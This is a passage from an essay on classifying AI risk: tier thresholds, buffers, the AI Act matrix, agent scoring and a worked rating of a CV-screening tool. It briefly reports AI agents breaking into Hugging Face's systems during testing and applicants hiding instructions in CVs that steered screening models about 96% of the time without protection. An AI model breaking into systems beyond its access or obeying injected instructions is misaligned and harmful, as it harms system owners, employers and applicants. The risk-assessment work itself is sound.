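Limits like these also need to state a time period. A 1% chance of serious harm each year becomes a 9.6% chance over ten years (1 − 0.99^10), well above the 5% in the example.

Caputo and colleagues think numerical tiers suit cyberattacks well. Organisations already report many attacks, which gives analysts a baseline. Minor harms should also appear before major ones, because AI will be able to break into weak systems before well-defended ones. This view may be optimistic, since Mengesha's team lacked data on how often attackers try and had to leave cyberattacks unclassified.

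Some harms, such as damage to public debate, may never be measurable in numbers. For these, assessors would write a scenario for each tier in advance. The top tier might be a country where fake reports prevent voters from finding out who won an election, and a lower tier might be fake reports that mislead one city for a day. Developers mostly start with capability thresholds now, but they would use them only where scenarios don't work either.

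Caputo and colleagues add safety buffers because every estimate can be wrong. The buffers put borderline systems in the higher tier. Suppose a tier starts at an expected harm of €1 million a year and estimates are often off by 20%. With a 20% buffer, a system estimated at €850,000 goes into that tier. Buffers should be larger for higher tiers, because mistakes there can do more harm. At a threshold of €100 million, the buffer might be 50%, so a system estimated at €60 million would go into the higher tier. These figures are invented, because the memo doesn't suggest buffer sizes.

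Developers would classify each model repeatedly:

- **Before training**, they forecast its abilities from the planned computing power, data and design. The forecast determines early precautions, such as security against theft.
- **During training**, they test partly trained versions to see whether the forecast was too low.
- **After training**, they test the model again, and once more after refining it and adding safeguards.
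- **After release**, they reassess it if the threat changes, for instance because someone finds a new way around its filters, or if new tools make it more capable.

An early classification could have helped in the summer of 2026, when OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face's systems during testing. The last stage is the hardest, because a new technique can make many old models more dangerous at once. Caputo and colleagues suggest testing one representative model from each group of similar models, but acknowledge that nobody has established whether similar models respond to new techniques the same way.

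### Scenarios for the AI Act

*AI Risk Assessment* (Novelli, Casolari and colleagues, 2024) adapts a method that climate scientists use. An assessor describes a realistic situation, then examines the hazard, the people and values it could reach, what makes those people vulnerable, the protections already in place, and how these factors interact.

Novelli and colleagues' main example is software that predicts whether a defendant will commit another crime. Poor training data may lead it to overestimate the risk for some ethnic groups. If nobody can see how the software reached its prediction, the error is hard to notice, and a judge who knows little about data may rely too much on the prediction. The same flaw does less damage in a court where lawyers can inspect the software's reasoning. Novelli and colleagues would therefore let the same software fall into different risk tiers in different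 settings.

They convert severity and likelihood into the AI Act's four tiers with a matrix:

| Severity | 0–20% | 20–40% | 40–60% | 60–80% | 80–100% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Major | Limited | High | Unacceptable | Unacceptable | Unacceptable |
| Serious | Minimal | High | High | Unacceptable | Unacceptable |
| Moderate | Minimal | Limited | High | High | High |
| Light | Minimal | Minimal | Limited | High | High |
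| Negligible | Minimal | Minimal | Minimal | Limited | Limited |

The likelihood bands are much too wide for rare disasters. A 15% chance of the worst kind of harm counts as limited risk, the tier usually associated with a requirement to tell people they are talking to a machine. The matrix also doesn't specify which event the likelihood refers to, or over what period. If wrongly rejecting a job applicant is a moderate harm, the CV-ranking tool is a minimal risk when rated per application, where the chance is 0.1%, but a high risk when rated per year, because it will almost certainly reject someone wrongly in that time.

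A second step checks whether the tier is proportionate. It compares what the tier's restrictions cost the system's purpose with the importance of the rights they protect:

Weight = (interference with the purpose × general importance of the purpose) ÷ (importance of protecting the right in this case × general importance of the right)

Each quantity gets a score of 1, 2, 4 or 16, and Novelli and colleagues treat a result from 1 to 4 as proportionate. For the crime-prediction software, they give a ban the maximum score for interfering with public safety and score everything else 4:

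(16 × 4) ÷ (4 × 4) = 4

The ban is barely within the range. If protecting the defendant's rights in this case scored 2 instead of 4, the result would be 8 and the ban would be disproportionate. That outcome depends on the scale's jump from 4 to 16. If the top score were 8, the two results would be 2 and 4, and the ban would be proportionate in both cases. As with risk matrices, the answer can depend on the labels. Novelli and colleagues accept that nobody can fix numerical values for rights in advance, and offer the formula as a way to support a judgement.

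They wrote before legislators finished the AI Act, and saw three uses for the method: assigning tiers, letting companies contest a high-risk classification, and managing risks inside a company. They thought assigning tiers was the least feasible. Contesting a classification would now depend on how courts interpret the disputed exemption in Article 6(3). Internal risk management is the easiest use to adopt because the Act already requires it for high-risk systems without prescribing a detailed method.

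### Scores for AI agents

The purchasing agent that gained access to a payment system kept its tier under the AI Act, because its purpose stayed the same. Liu, Saxena and Asthana (2026), in *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)*, propose a scheme that would register the change. An organisation scores its agent from 1 to 3 on twelve dimensions, including these:

| Dimension | 1 | 2 | 3 |
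|---|---|---|---|
| Action authority | Reads or advises | Creates or changes content | Carries out transactions with full authority |
| System reach | One internal system | Several internal systems | Other domains or third parties' systems |
| Memory | None | Within a session | Long-term |
| Chained actions | Independent actions | Linked steps that can set each other off | Continuous loops without human involvement |
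| Reversibility | Full | Partial | None, or effects that spread |

An agent is in the high tier if it scores 3 on anything or is fully autonomous. Otherwise, it is medium if it scores 2 on anything and low if every score is 1. While the purchasing agent drafts emails for staff to check, its highest score might be 2, which would make it medium. Once it can make payments on its own, it scores 3 for action authority and moves to high. Liu and colleagues tell users to reassess an agent whenever its abilities, tools or setting change.

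The rule also includes an average score, meant to help separate low from medium, but it never changes the result. An average of 1.5 requires at least one score of 2, which is already enough for medium. The tier depends only on the worst score, so many harmless features can't hide a dangerous one.

Liu and colleagues apply the method to seven typical kinds of agent and rate four as high risk, three as medium and none as low. They expect critics to call this too restrictive, and give the example of voice technology that Britain's National Health Service introduced despite its high-risk features. They say it has made clinical work much more efficient. They reply that finding a danger early gives developers time to build safeguards. That is a good reason to flag the danger, but a scheme that puts most agents in the top tier doesn't help a regulator decide which to inspect first.

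ARC has not yet been validated. Its scores are illustrative, and at least one is hard to reconcile with the scheme's own wording. Liu and colleagues describe transaction agents as making purchases and payments, but give them 1 for action authority, the score for agents that only read or advise. An agent with full authority to pay would score 3, which would raise its tier from medium to high. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that users may interpret the dimensions differently. ARC also doesn't measure likelihood, so an agent that sends one payment in 100 to the wrong account gets the same tier as one that misdirects one in a million.

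### A list of requirements

None of these proposals fixes every fault in existing ratings, but they cover many of them between them. A more complete scheme would have to meet nine requirements:

| Requirement | Fault it addresses |
|---|---|
| State the event and the period | The CV tool's likelihood of harm can be 0.1% or practically 100% |
| Record exposure separately | The EU's list treats 500 applications a year like 2 million |
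| Publish the severity scale | Psychiatrists rated the same chatbot answers by different standards |
| Give a range | A single figure hides how little the assessor knows |
| Allow "unclassifiable" | People mistake missing evidence for low risk |
| List triggers for re-rating | An agent can gain access to payments and keep its tier |
| Look across systems | Fifty employers can reject the same person because of one fault |
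| Use an assessor without a stake | A provider can choose the most convenient of several opinions |
| Test the scheme | Assessors can agree and still be wrong |

Assessors will often need the "unclassifiable" outcome. In *AgentStripes*, Naik, Poudel and colleagues (2026) grade how well developers have engineered an AI agent, on a scale from 0 to 7. They tried the method on 30 publicly available agents, using only code and documentation, and could not determine a level for 12 of them because the language models acting as judges had not seen the necessary files. They also record how strong the evidence is, and an agent can't get above level 2 unless someone has shown its safety features working in actual runs.

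An "unclassifiable" rating needs to carry duties of its own. Otherwise, a provider could avoid a high tier by measuring nothing. A regulator could apply the higher tier's safeguards for, say, six months while the provider collects evidence.

### Testing the scheme itself

Few schemes meet the last requirement. Irigoyen and colleagues find that methods for assessing AI risk are often theoretical or limited to one field, without broad testing in real organisations.

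Two recent studies test whether repeated assessments give the same rating. When Naik and colleagues had the same evidence judged again, 27 of 30 agents got the same level. When the evidence shown to the judges changed, only 11 of 22 did. Assessors normally collect their own evidence, so agreement in practice is probably closer to the lower figure. Naik and colleagues had revised their rules after seeing the first results, and they propose a separate validation study.

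*Beyond the Mandate* (2026), a security analysis of a system that lets AI agents make payments, reports a more encouraging result. Eight people independently assessed threats that one researcher had already rated, answering 21 detailed questions about each. The researchers calculated severity bands from the answers, and these matched the original in 111 of 120 cases (92.5%). They had set a target for agreement beforehand, so they couldn't lower it after seeing the data. Splitting one vague judgement into many narrow ones may explain much of the success. But all eight people received the same description of each threat, and their agreement with the original ratings doesn't show that those ratings were right.

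A fuller trial would compare ratings with harm. It could work like this:

1. A regulator picks 60 systems already in use, in fields such as hiring and billing where people can count mistakes. It includes borderline systems as well as obvious ones.
2. Five teams rate every system without consulting each other. For half of the systems they get the same file, and for the rest they collect their own evidence.
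3. Each team records a tier and a 90% range for the harm over the next year. The regulator publishes its target for agreement before it opens the results.
4. A separate group measures the harm by rechecking random samples of decisions and surveying the people affected. It doesn't rely on news reports.
5. After a year, the regulator compares the ratings with the measurements.

If a team's 90% ranges are well calibrated, about 54 of its 60 should contain the measured harm. If only 36 do, the team is far too confident. The regulator would also check how many of the most harmful systems had received a low tier, though that figure would be rough. If 10 systems turned out to be very harmful and the teams had put 8 of them in the top tier, the scheme's true success rate could be anywhere from 44% to 97%.

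Ratings can also change the harm they predict. Suppose the teams put a medical chatbot in the top tier, and its supplier responds by having a doctor check every answer. If the chatbot then harms nobody, the rating looks like a mistake. The teams should therefore keep their ratings sealed until the year is over, unless they find a danger so serious that people need protection at once.

The trial could also show how many assessors a scheme needs for a reliable average. The regulator should also compare the scheme with something much simpler, such as the EU's list or a ranking by number of users. If the simpler method works just as well for identifying harmful systems, the elaborate one isn't worth the extra effort. For catastrophes, a trial can measure how closely assessors agree and test some of the steps that lead to harm, but it can't compare the final ratings with outcomes.

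### Rating the CV tool from start to finish

The CV-ranking example has so far assumed an error rate, which an assessor would have to measure. Researchers have already developed a suitable test for a related problem. In *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?*, Gao, Jiang and Yan (2026) gave 14 language models 24,024 pairs of invented applicants who were identical except for their names, one typical of Black Americans and the other of White Americans. The models decided whether to call each applicant.

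For the CV tool, an independent assessor takes a random sample of 20,000 applications. Whenever a CV reveals a disability, the assessor removes that detail and runs the CV again. It counts as an error if the tool rejected the original but accepts the new version, and a recruiter agrees that the applicant met the job's requirements. Suppose the assessor finds 20 errors. By chance, a sample like this could have come from a tool that averages anywhere from about 12 to 31 errors per 20,000 applications, with 95% confidence:

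12 ÷ 20,000 × 2,000,000 = 1,200 a year

31 ÷ 20,000 × 2,000,000 = 3,100 a year

The test can also miss errors, such as when the tool reacts to a two-year gap between jobs that the assessor didn't recognise as a sign of illness. If the test misses up to half of the errors, the upper end rises to 6,200.

Next the assessor needs published tiers. Suppose a regulator has adopted these, with a bigger buffer at the higher threshold:

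| Tier | Wrongful rejections a year | To qualify, the whole range must stay below |
|---|---|---|
| Low | Fewer than 10 | 9 |
| Medium | 10 to 999 | 800 |
| High | 1,000 or more, or one person wrongly rejected by at least 10 employers | – |

The full record would look like this:

| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Event | The tool rejects a qualified applicant because of a disability |
| Period | One calendar year |
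| Exposure | 2 million applications to 50 employers, of which 200,000 come from 4,000 people in the affected group |
| Severity | One lost chance at a job per error; repeated rejection of one person counts as worse |
| Best estimate | 2,000 errors a year |
| Range | 1,200 to 6,200 |
| Unclassifiable | Discrimination by race or gender, which nobody has tested |
| Re-rating | After a new model, a new scoring method or a large rise in applications |
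| Tier | High |

Even the lowest figure in the range is above 1,000, so the uncertainty doesn't affect the tier. The EU's list leads to the same result with much less work, but this rating, unlike the EU's, can change when the tool does.

Suppose the supplier cuts the error rate to a tenth of its current level, which would mean about 200 wrongful rejections a year. A new sample of 20,000 applications would contain about 2 errors, and the estimated range, allowing for missed errors, would be 24 to 1,440 wrongful rejections a year. The tool would stay in the high tier because the supplier wouldn't yet have shown that it belongs lower. With a sample of 100,000 applications and 10 errors, the upper end would fall to about 740, and the tool could move to medium.

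That holds only if the errors are spread out. If all 50 employers use the tool the same way, the 200 rejections could fall on four people, each wrongly rejected 50 times, and the tool would still be rated high. Real data show this concern is reasonable. *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring* (2026) examines screening models from the vendor pymetrics, some of which several employers share. Of the people who applied for ten positions, 4% were rejected for all ten. The study doesn't show that these rejections were wrong. But in an earlier experiment with 83,000 applications, the share of applicants rejected everywhere was about what independent decisions would produce.

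Having recruiters read the rejected CVs could also lower the tier. If they caught half the errors, the range would be 600 to 3,100, which is still high. They would have to catch about seven out of eight errors to bring the upper end below 800. This may be difficult. *Can AI Judge You?* (Roy, Majumdar and Deb, 2026) cites an experiment in which biased AI recommendations changed reviewers' decisions.

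A new model needs a new rating even if the supplier considers it an upgrade. Gao and colleagues found that OpenAI's 2023 model GPT-3.5-turbo called applicants with White-sounding names 2.12 percentage points more often than those with Black-sounding names. Its successor GPT-4o-mini favoured Black-sounding names by 0.61 points, and GPT-5.4-mini showed no clear preference. The largest gap among all the models was 3.01 points in favour of Black-sounding names, in a small model from Meta.

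These gaps also understate how often a name mattered. With GPT-3.5-turbo, changing the name changed the decision in 1,396 pairs, or 5.8%. The White-sounding name won 953 times and the Black-sounding name 443 times, so many of the effects cancelled out in the average:

(953 − 443) ÷ 24,024 = 2.12%

A rating should therefore report both figures, since an applicant who loses an interview because of their name is not helped when someone else benefits from the opposite error.

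A rating for the model alone would also miss the effects of how an employer sets it up. Roy and colleagues tested four models on 210 CVs and found little or no bias based on applicants' names. But when a model compared two CVs, its choice depended significantly on which came first. Numerical scores generally reflected differences in qualifications better than a pass or fail. Applicants could also hide instructions to the AI in their CVs. Such attempts succeeded about 96% of the time without protection, but less than 6% of the time when the prompt clearly separated the CV from the employer's instructions.

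The assessor may struggle to find anyone who has the necessary data. Claims Journal's *Workday Must Face California Lawsuit Over AI Bias in Job Screening Tools* (2026) reports that in June 2026 a judge allowed claims to proceed against the software company Workday, which is accused of unlawfully screening out job applicants. No court has decided whether the discrimination happened. Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026) reports that more than 11,500 organisations use the company's software. Workday argues that it made none of the decisions, and that each customer chooses and configures the features. If so, an employer sees only its own rejections, and the vendor may know little about how each employer uses the tool. A regulator would need the power to get data from both the vendor and the employers.

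### Objections to a fuller assessment

Suppose staff cost €40 an hour and take three minutes on average to check an application. Checking the sample of 20,000 would take 1,000 hours and cost €40,000, or 2 cents for each of the tool's 2 million applications. A small employer with 500 applications a year could check them all for €1,000, but that is €2 per application, 100 times as much.

Novelli and colleagues concede that detailed assessment could discourage companies from using AI in the short run. They suggest that authorities publish the main risk factors for each field, that software do part of the assessment, and that a few companies try the method first. They give no figures, but they expect lower costs in the long run because fewer systems would be placed in too high a tier. The small employer's tool, for example, would be high-risk under the EU's list. If the employer finds no errors,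 a detailed assessment would rate the tool low-risk, because the upper limit is about 3 wrongful rejections a year, or 6 allowing for missed ones.

**Legal certainty.** Unlike a place on the EU's list, a measured tier comes only after the supplier has built the tool, and it can depend on luck. The small employer's tool makes an error in 1 of every 1,000 applications, so the chance of finding at least one error in a year's 500 applications is:

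1 − 0.999^500 = 39%

One error would raise the upper limit to about 11 and move the tool to medium. Its tier could therefore change from year to year even if the tool stayed the same. Novelli and colleagues also expect critics to object that national authorities would apply a flexible method unevenly. They answer that assessment has to depend on context, and that the Commission and the EU's Court of Justice would supervise it. Supervision may limit differences between countries, but it doesn't help a supplier who needs to know a tool's tier before investing. A list could set the starting tier, with strong evidence needed to change it.

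A range from 1,200 to 6,200 looks more precise than it is, because the upper end rests on a guess that the test misses up to half of the errors. The assessor has to publish that guess so that others can challenge it. The invented estimate for biological weapons ran from one attack every 2 years to one every 1,350, so a number would add little there. Caputo and colleagues would use scenarios instead when the uncertainty is that large.

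**Benefits.** The rating counts the people the tool harms but not those it helps. Human recruiters discriminate too. In the experiment with 83,000 applications, employers contacted applicants with White-sounding names 1.6 percentage points more often, a wider gap than most of the newer models showed. If recruiters working alone would wrongly reject 3,000 people a year because of a disability, a tool that wrongly rejects 2,000 prevents 1,000 of those rejections, and banning it would make things worse.

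Caputo and colleagues agree that benefits should count eventually, but would leave them out until researchers can measure them better. A regulator could start sooner with hiring by running the same test on recruiters' decisions. It could then publish both the total harm and the difference from human recruiters. Benefits such as medical discoveries are much harder to attribute to one model.

**Harms without numbers.** Counting lost chances at a job leaves out what it is like to be shut out of work. *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics* (2026) describes a man who learned that the firms he had applied to all used the same algorithm, which seemed to have marked him down because of his mental health condition. The paper also raises the possibility that being considered by a human might be valuable in itself. If so, even an error-free tool deprives applicants of something, and testing it on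 a sample of CVs would not reveal the loss. Legislators could protect human consideration directly, for example by giving applicants the right to have a person read their application.

### Requirements that conflict

Looking for harm across systems conflicts with privacy. To find the four people whom every employer rejects, someone has to combine all 50 employers' records and link them to information about disabilities. A leak could do those applicants more harm than the tool does. The assessor could use coded identities and delete the data afterwards, but legislators and data protection authorities would have to decide whether the search justifies the remaining risk of a leak.

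Frequent re-rating makes a tier more accurate but less predictable. If every model update required a new sample, a supplier that updated monthly would spend €480,000 a year at the costs above, and might delay improvements to save money. A regulator could require a short test after each update and a full one only if the results change noticeably, but the short test will miss some faults.

The supplier usually knows the tool best, so an independent assessor may lack useful knowledge. The supplier could run the tests while an outside assessor chooses the sample and repeats part of the work, much as the engineers in Gujarat did with pollution readings.

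Wide ranges and large buffers protect people from underclassification, but they can push so many systems into the top tier that it no longer helps anyone set priorities. A regulator can shrink the ranges by paying for better evidence, or shrink the buffers and accept that it will rate more of the dangerous systems too low.

Caputo and colleagues want governments to decide, after public debate, how much risk is acceptable, and suggest surveys of the people affected as a starting point. They describe two ways to choose safeguards that meet those limits. A developer could pick the cheapest combination that reduces the risk to the acceptable level, or a regulator could prescribe particular safeguards whatever they cost. Letting developers choose encourages them to find cheaper protection, but it requires reliable figures for how well each safeguard works. When those figures are missing, as they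 are for most catastrophic risks, prescribed safeguards are easier to check.
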